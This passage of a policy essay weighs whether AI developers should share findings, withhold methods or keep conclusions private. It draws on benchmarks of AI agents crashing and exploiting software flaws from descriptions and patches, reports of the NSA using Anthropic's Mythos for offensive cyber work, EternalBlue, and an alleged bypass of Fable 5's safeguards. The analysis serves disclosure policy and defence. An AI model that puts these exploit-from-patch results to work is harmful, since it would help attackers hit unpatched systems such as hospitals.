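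Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because people don't waste time wondering whether the problem is impossible. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, though this is only an anecdote. Shevlane and colleagues made the same point about the atomic bomb.

A proof also reveals who holds the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that if a quantum computer able to run the attack already existed, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to run the attack with far fewer resources.

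Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." This is one author's view, and Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to follow Google's example. But Gidney's view carries some weight because Gidney had agreed to the secrecy and enjoyed making the proof, and then judged the benefits "negligible".

The objections apply less when a developer shares a conclusion privately with a security agency. If Orrin Labs tells only the NSA about Tarn, it won't draw a crowd or show rivals that the thing can be done, unless the news leaks. Sharing the conclusion could still expose its holder, because anyone who steals the agency's copy of Orrin Labs' two sentences learns whose computers to break into next.

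### Two months against three years

A week before the announcement, Google set 2029 as its target for moving to cryptography that quantum computers can't break, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026). In April, Deeplinks' *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) counted 33 months to that deadline. The secret lasted about two of those months, or 6% of the time. Other organizations have later deadlines. Long and colleagues cite US guidance that sensitive federal systems should replace their digital signatures by 2031, and a draft NIST plan that would disallow the old algorithms only after 2035. On any of these timelines, reconstruction took much less time than the migration is due to take.

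The failure did little harm, because nobody has a machine that can run the circuits. An attacker needs both the machine and the circuits, so Schrottenloher's preprint has not yet put anyone's keys at risk. One forecast that Long and colleagues cite puts the machine's arrival between 2027 and 2033. If it arrives in 2029, keeping the circuits secret until June 2026 will not have delayed any attack.

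Publishing the estimate probably helped defenders more than withholding the details did. The internet company Cloudflare attributes Google's 2029 date to Google's own result and one from another team, Oratomic, which also deliberately left out crucial details. If Cloudflare is right, the research shortened Google's timeline for the fix, and publishing the estimates gave other organizations the same reason to hurry.

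Google's decision was still reasonable at the time. Gidney thinks there is between a 10% and 50% chance that a machine capable of these attacks could exist within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might then fail to replace their cryptography in time, and detailed circuits might help attackers more than defenders. Babbush and colleagues add that security researchers usually keep software flaws private for a few months, but often wait longer when the fix requires new hardware or a change to technical standards, as they believe it does for quantum attacks. However, a difficult fix means the details must stay secret for longer, and it doesn't make them any harder for others to work out.

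Withholding only the method is much easier to defend when the fix is quick. Within one business day, OpenAI repaired the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and few attackers could have rebuilt the method that fast from a general description. But a skilled outsider could have repeated the experiment with AI-designed toxins well before the first patches were ready, so Microsoft's team kept the conclusion private too. A conclusion needs as much protection as the method when outsiders can easily rebuild the method from it.

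### What a short description adds

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could exploit 15 known software flaws with and without their public descriptions. It exploited 87% of them with the descriptions and 7%, or one flaw, without them. The sample was tiny and the model is now very old, but the result suggested that descriptions provided most of what an attacker needed.

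A larger test found a smaller effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. This proves that the agent found the right flaw, though a crash is a long way from control of the machine. The agent worked with one of four levels of information:

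- the program's source code alone
- the code and a short description of the flaw
- also a record of where the program crashes
- also the patch and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.5% of cases with the code alone. Adding the description nearly tripled that rate to 9.4% (141 of 1,507), though the typical description was only 24 words long and the typical program had more than 387,000 lines. The crash record and the patch raised the rate much further.

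The 3.5% figure understates the threat from an attacker who has no description of the flaw, because the test counted only the target flaw and a criminal could use any flaw that worked. When Wang and colleagues let agents search current software for any flaw, the agents found previously unknown ones.

They also cite two older measurements of how long it takes to reproduce or find a flaw. Human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, while automated testing tools took a median of 324 days to find flaws in projects they checked continuously. The figures come from different studies of different flaws, so their ratio means little, but a description clearly saves a lot of searching.

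### What a patch gives away

A patch is itself a disclosure, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can use that comparison. It used 100 real flaws from 53 projects and gave the agents the old and new programs in compiled form, without source code or any description. The agents had to crash the old program and, in a separate test, exploit it to read a secret file on a server.

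OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reproduced the flaw in 88 cases and completed an exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 reproduced it in 85 and completed six exploits, while Kimi K3 reproduced it in 64 and completed none. An attempt with GPT-5.6 took a little over two hours on average and cost about $28. One attempt in five succeeded, so each working exploit cost roughly $140. Specialists have traditionally needed days or weeks for such work.

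Wijayadi and colleagues then repeated some of the GPT-5.6 tests with different information. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones.

| Study and task | Model | What changed | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: exploit | GPT-4 | Description | 7% | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues: crash | GPT-4.1 | Description | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues: crash | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 55% | 90% |
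| The same: exploit | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 10% | 25% |
| The same, with the patch already supplied: crash | GPT-5.6 | Description | 90% | 86% |
| The same, with the patch already supplied: exploit | GPT-5.6 | Description | 24% | 20% |

The comparison with and without the patch used only 20 flaws, so the rise in exploits from two to five could be chance. The rise in crashes, from 11 to 18, is less likely to be. The researchers also read the logs of all 26 successful exploits in the main test and found that the patch pointed directly to the flaw in 17 of them.

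Once GPT-5.6 had the patch, a description of the flaw made no clear difference. Orrin Labs therefore has a good reason to keep its description of the Ledgerpost flaw private until the patch is out, but much less reason afterwards.

The table also suggests that hints are losing value. Without a hint, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of flaws when it could read the source code, while GPT-5.6 reproduced 55% with only the compiled program, which is harder to understand. The comparison is rough because the newer test used a small selection of flaws from the same collection and allowed many more steps. Still, a model that can find most flaws by itself gains less from being told where to look.

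The exploit figures should be discounted somewhat. The researchers had special permission to run the models with safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would probably get more refusals. They also compiled the programs without some standard protections, and only two of GPT-5.6's 20 successful exploits still worked when they turned those protections on. They used old flaws on test servers, so the results don't show how soon real attackers exploit a flaw after a patch is released.

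Even a cheap model can often write an exploit from a patch when the patch is readable source code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes demonstration exploits from the code changes that fix a flaw, before anyone has published an analysis. Its best version succeeded with 85.3% of the flaws tested, and another succeeded with 79.5% at an average cost of 25 cents per flaw.

Cheap models are also becoming good enough to attack software without such help. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports on tests by the security company XBOW. Most mid-priced models could now complete moderately complex tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier, and they cost so little that an attacker can run them many times. GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 had done with it. Some of the mid-priced models are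 open-weight, so no company can cut off an attacker who uses them.

Defenders can use AI too, but a correct repair is harder to produce than a crash. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 repair tasks. A task counted as fully solved only if the patch passed both security tests and checks that the program still behaved correctly. On average, 83.1% of the agents' patches stopped the original attack, but the agents fully solved only 45.3% of the tasks. A maintainer who only reran Tarn's exploit could easily accept a bad patch.

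A good patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Almost two months after Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, 3% of the most popular secure websites were still vulnerable. Wijayadi and colleagues cite research showing that even critical systems can stay unpatched for months or years.

The next table compares the two times for four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Time to rebuild the method | Time to fix | Did secrecy last long enough? |
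|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum circuits | Two months | About three years to Google's target | No |
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Unknown | One business day | Probably |
| AI-designed toxins that evade screening | Hours, for someone with the tools and skill | One or two weeks for the first patch | Yes, because the team also kept the conclusion private |
| A software flaw after its patch is public | About two hours per AI attempt, most of which fail | Weeks to years for slow users | Not for slow users |

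In the last row, withholding the exploit still helps users who install the patch on the first day. If a hospital takes two months to install it, withholding the exploit does little more than make an attacker run a few AI attempts to recreate it.

### The words that narrow a search

A conclusion can reveal that something is possible, where to look for it, or how to do it. Google deliberately revealed that something was possible, and also revealed part of where to look. The software tests mostly measure how much it helps to know where to look, and in those tests a single word can matter a great deal.

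Suppose an attacker reads the redacted report on Tarn and wants to find the flaw in Ledgerpost. The numbers below are invented, except for 400,000 lines, which is close to the size of a typical program in CyberGym. Each row adds one detail to those above it.

| Detail in the report | Programs left | Lines of code left to search |
|---|---|---|
| "Widely used server software" | 2,000 | 800 million |
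| "File-transfer" | 40 | 16 million |
| "Common in hospitals and utilities" | 5 | 2 million |
| Works "without a password" | 5 | 100,000 |
| The general type of flaw | 5 | 20,000 |

"File-transfer" narrows the search most, by a factor of 50. "Without a password" narrows it by a factor of 20, because it limits the search to code that runs before a visitor logs in. By the last row, adding the name Ledgerpost would narrow the search only fivefold. Orrin Labs removed the name, but the phrase that replaced it reveals most of the same information.

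A conclusion that narrows the list of programs to search also lowers the cost of searching. Attempts by GPT-5.6 cost about $37 per program when it had no patch to compare. At that price, one attempt on each of 2,000 programs would cost about $73,000, while one attempt on each of five would cost less than $200. Real server software may take longer to search than the test programs, and most attempts would not produce a working exploit. But a foreign intelligence service could afford either search, while a small criminal group might be able to afford only the smaller one.

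If Orrin Labs had left out just the word "file-transfer", the attacker would have had to search a million lines instead of 20,000. An analyst who wants to know which institutions are in danger would have lost little. The analyst most needs the success rates and the three weeks of preparation, and these don't narrow the search, although an attacker could learn from them that the effort might be worthwhile.

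### Whether outsiders can rebuild elicitation

None of these tests measured how long outsiders take to rebuild a withheld elicitation technique, so the evidence about elicitation is indirect.

Anyone can buy some kinds of elicitation instead of rebuilding them. When Wijayadi and colleagues raised GPT-5.6's reasoning effort from none to the maximum, it went from no exploits in 20 tasks to five, and the average cost rose from about $2 to $31. Three attempts at each task instead of one raised the exploit rate from 11.7% to 25%. Changing tools can also help. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four ready-made agent programs that had similar success rates but solved different tasks. Together, the programs solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best one alone. An outsider with money could use these methods to replace part of Orrin Labs' three weeks of work without knowing what the engineers did.

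Inventive techniques may be harder to rebuild. GPT-3's users went many months without step-by-step prompting, but nobody had told them that there was anything to find. Once researchers described the technique, anyone could use it, because the description included everything they needed. Outsiders who read that "special tools" raised Tarn's success from zero to seven in ten learn that better tools are worth building, but not what those tools do.

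Someone rebuilding the Ledgerpost exploit can also compare the patched and unpatched versions of the program, but nothing Orrin Labs releases would reveal its prompts in the same way. An outsider looking for the prompts also needs access to Tarn or a similar model, and Orrin Labs can watch its customers for suspicious experiments. These are reasons to expect elicitation techniques to stay secret longer than exploits do. But a technique that works on many models has no scheduled fix, so it would have to stay secret for as long as people use those models.

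Orrin Labs could measure the reconstruction time by giving the redacted report and access to Tarn to engineers who had not seen the original work, then recording how long they took to reach seven successes in ten. If they needed three days instead of three weeks, the report would reveal much of the method.

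## Whether withholding the method keeps agency use defensive

The engineers in that experiment would need access to Tarn, which a security agency may already have. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other partners get it. An agency in that position can use the model as well as read about it, which matters for the main argument in favour of withholding methods:

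1. To attack a computer network, an agency needs a working method, such as an exploit.
2. To assess a threat, it needs only a reliable conclusion.
3. An agency that receives only the conclusion can't easily get the method some other way.
4. A developer that shares the conclusion and withholds the method therefore helps the agency assess the threat without helping it attack anyone.

If this is right, developers can share findings without having to trust an agency's intentions. But the first three steps all have problems, and the third has the most.

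### A conclusion can start an offensive programme

The first step is true of the attack itself, because a risk rating doesn't enable anyone to break into a server. But an agency also has to decide which tools to pay for, often long before it has an exploit, and a conclusion can influence that decision. An offensive unit could learn from Orrin Labs' two sentences that it should ask for Tarn.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 seems to have encouraged interest in offensive uses. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the news prompted discussions in the US intelligence community about how such tools might find and exploit weaknesses in adversaries' systems. Morgan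 Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, saw "a huge potential" for the offensive side.

This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that a new programme began. US agencies were hacking foreign networks long before Mythos, and Anthropic had told some officials more than it told the public. An alarming conclusion can also encourage restraint. A New York Times story from August, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), mentions that some Chinese officials had begun talking privately about arms control for AI.

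### A bare conclusion is easy to misread

The second step depends on the word "reliable". Even a true conclusion can mislead people who don't know how the testers reached it.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard from the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. After The Economist quoted him, people online began to speculate that AI had become far more disruptive than anyone had realized. The Economist's defence editor later posted a correction, which Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays. A US official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-teaming exercise to test the security of internal networks.

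Authorized testers may start from inside a network or know its layout, so their success doesn't show that a foreign hacker could do the same. Two or three sentences about the conditions of the exercise would have prevented much of the confusion without revealing an exploit. So the second step is true only if the conclusion comes with some of the detail a redacted report would contain.

### What the NSA did with Mythos

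Mythos is the main test of the third step. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before any external release, according to a company official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. The briefings covered the model's full offensive and defensive capabilities, and included CAISI and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. It isn't public whether officials saw any exploits or prompts.

Anthropic then gave selected organizations the model itself through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. About 50 partners had access at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the company named only some of them. In April, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said the agency was among the unnamed partners. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according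 to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Axios did not know how the NSA was using the model, but other organizations with access were mostly using it to scan their own systems.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources said about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping the NSA use the model and customize it for specialized applications. The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were assisting with active operations.

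TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious account of the same report. In this version, the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft systems for vulnerabilities, and has since begun exploring offensive uses. Exploring offensive uses is very different from carrying out offensive operations, and neither account establishes which the NSA is doing.

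The agency's access soon became less certain. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. Some NSA analysts learned a week later that they were losing access, though one of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions under previous arrangements. Anthropic restored both models on June 30.

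By August, officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had ordered its own departments and contractors to remove Anthropic's products. The NSA was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament".

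On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing members to one of three new access tiers for security professionals, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Each tier includes Mythos 5.1 and gives qualifying users fewer automatic blocks on cyber work. If the NSA still has access through Glasswing, it can now use a newer model than the one it started with.

The accounts of offensive work all rely on unnamed officials or other people familiar with the arrangement, and none identifies an exploit that the NSA made with Mythos and used in an operation. But several outlets, with sources inside and outside the government, report that the agency had the model and was interested in its offensive uses. These reports are enough to cast doubt on the third step.

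Anthropic's public limits on military use would not have prevented any of this. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was over two restrictions, on domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and neither covers breaking into a foreign government's computers.

### An agency that can make its own exploits

An agency with a capable model may not need anyone else's exploits. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on another machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attack chains, and calls this ability a primary reason for restricting the model's release.

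The overnight exploits are anecdotes from the company that makes the model, with no success rate reported. The NSA's targets are also harder than an ordinary program on a test machine. Still, NSA staff do have security training, and they have the resources to make many more attempts than a few engineers working overnight.

How much protection remains depends on what the agency wants to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign network exposes 20 programs to the internet, including Ledgerpost, and that an exploit for any of them would let the agency in. Each month, the agency has a 1% chance of finding an exploit for each program without Tarn, and a 10% chance with it. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one exploit that month is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance for each program and *n* is the number of programs.

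| What the agency has | Chance of entering the network with 20 programs | Chance of entering a server that runs only Ledgerpost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 18% | 1% |
| Its own staff and Tarn | 88% | 10% |
| Orrin Labs' exploit, assuming it always works | 100% | 100% |

For the large network, withholding the exploit lowers the chance of a break-in by 82 percentage points if the agency lacks Tarn, but by only 12 if it has Tarn. For the single server, the reduction is 90 points even if the agency has Tarn. So withholding one exploit can still do a lot to protect the users of one program, such as the hospitals that run Ledgerpost, but it does little to protect a large target from an agency that has Tarn, because the agency can look for another way in.

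### What the details still add

The third step is weaker than it looks, but it is partly right. Even an agency that could find a method itself would save time and skilled labour by receiving it. Orrin Labs' two engineers spent three weeks preparing Tarn, and an agency given the method could have its best people spend those weeks on other work.

The engineers inside the NSA are indirect evidence that such help is useful. If anyone could get everything out of Mythos by typing a request, Anthropic and the agency would have had little reason to put half a dozen specialists there. Anthropic also built tools to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster, and it releases them only to trusted security teams that ask. In some cases its researchers built software around the model that let it turn flaws into exploits without human help. A developer worried about offence should therefore guard these tools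 and its engineers' time more carefully than any one exploit, since an agency would probably take longer to rediscover an elicitation technique than an exploit.

Many agencies don't have the model. CISA was left out of the first release and received full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The NSA lost part of its access within weeks of the reports about its offensive work. Most foreign agencies never had any access. A method from the developer would still be very useful to all of them.

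This limit may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Semafor put the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones. Once an open-source model is as capable as Mythos, an agency could run it on its own computers.

### EternalBlue and the problem of theft

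An agency can also lose a method it meant to keep secret. The best-known example is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. The Washington Post reported in 2017, citing former officials, that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen it.

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been publishing stolen NSA tools since the previous year, put EternalBlue online. On May 12, WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North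 Korea for the attack.

The WannaCry attack came 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, which many organizations had not installed. WannaCry's makers did not have to find the flaw or write the exploit, because the NSA had already done both.

The theft of EternalBlue from the NSA is a reason for Orrin Labs to withhold the Ledgerpost exploit even from an agency whose intentions it trusts. But no company had given EternalBlue to the NSA, so developers could not have prevented the theft by withholding exploits. An agency that uses a model like Mythos to build its own collection of exploits runs the same risk of theft, even if developers withhold theirs.

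Access to a model can leak too. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records that unauthorized users gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor. The entry describes no actual harm, but someone with stolen access to Mythos could produce many more exploits than the few that a stolen file usually contains.

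### How withholding can harm defence

People on the security side object that the argument counts only the attacks that withholding prevents and ignores the repairs that it delays.

Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to the New York Times story. CISA's experience supports them. About a month after getting access, the agency was using Mythos to search government code, and two people familiar with the audits told Reuters that the work had already uncovered a large number of flaws. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, notes that Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were. A briefing on what Mythos could do did not enable CISA to run these audits, which could have started about two months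 sooner if the agency had received the model in April.

These examples concern access to a model, so they don't show that agencies need a developer's exploits or prompts. More findings also don't help if nobody has time to deal with them. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic thought that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. But Adamski pointed out that attack and defence often depend on the same discovery. An agency that finds a flaw in an enemy's network may learn that American systems have the same flaw, and it then has to be able to defend them.

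Another complaint is that officials can't verify what companies tell them. During talks about access in April, one administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The suspicion was reasonable, since a company can profit from warnings that make its product sound powerful. UK AISI, which had access, then tested Mythos Preview itself and found it was a step up from earlier models.

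Britain had the model, so it could check the claim without receiving Anthropic's exploits. But this access weakens the third step, because a tester who can confirm that a model writes exploits can keep the exploits it writes. Giving the model only to a civilian testing body might not keep the two uses apart. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI.

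In June the positions were reversed, and Anthropic complained that the government had given it a conclusion without evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter of June 12 contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique it believed was behind the order. It found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

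This is one side's account, and the government may have known things it could not share. But the government acted on a finding that Anthropic couldn't examine. Customers lost two models for more than two weeks, and outsiders still can't tell whether the order was justified. A full demonstration to Anthropic at the outset would have let the two sides argue about facts and carried little risk, because Anthropic already had the model and was responsible for fixing its safeguards.

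The last complaint is that withholding the method makes agencies depend on developers. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is "playing catch-up". If a developer decides what an agency may know, the agency will share the developer's mistakes. Defenders may also learn of a danger too late to prepare for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* attributes this risk partly to poor information-sharing inside the government. The Mythos case lends the complaint some support, because CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, started later than the companies Anthropic had chosen.

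### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed a permanent body through which AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange such information. Rebecca Hersman researches AI governance at GovAI and used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. She described the government's handling of Mythos as a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

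Companies would give the centre findings about what their models can do, patterns of suspicious use, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing their models. They would also ask the centre whether particular information was too hazardous to release. They would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users. In return, cleared staff at the companies would learn what the agencies know about real attackers, which would help them design tests and filters. The centre would also run classified evaluations of models.

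Only a small core of staff would have full clearances. Others would receive one-time briefings or tearlines like those intelligence agencies already use. Hersman would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where no established channel exists, and leave most cyber matters to other bodies.

The law can discourage companies from sharing what they find. Export controls restrict information that could help someone build such weapons, and a company that passes on a controlled finding may face civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent is safer even when the government wants the information. Companies that pool information may also worry about antitrust law. Hersman thinks a formal body with a clear mandate could reduce both problems, though export rules might need new legislation.

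Under the proposal's firewalls, nobody could use the shared threat data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement, and the centre itself would have no foreign intelligence collection duties. But Hersman's proposal doesn't ban the use of a company's finding in an offensive cyber operation. The centre would bring in the NSA's technical specialists and exchange staff with the Department of Defense, so even with the firewalls, someone could read a high-risk prompt there and remember it after returning to a unit that hacks foreign networks.

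The gap matters less for biology, where Hersman wants to begin. The United States gave up biological weapons decades ago and is party to the treaty that bans them, so its agencies have no lawful offensive use for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous. The main reasons to withhold such a method from the centre would be the risks of theft and accidental release. If the centre later took on cyber findings, companies would have good reason to ask for a ban on offensive use and for someone outside the participating agencies to check compliance.
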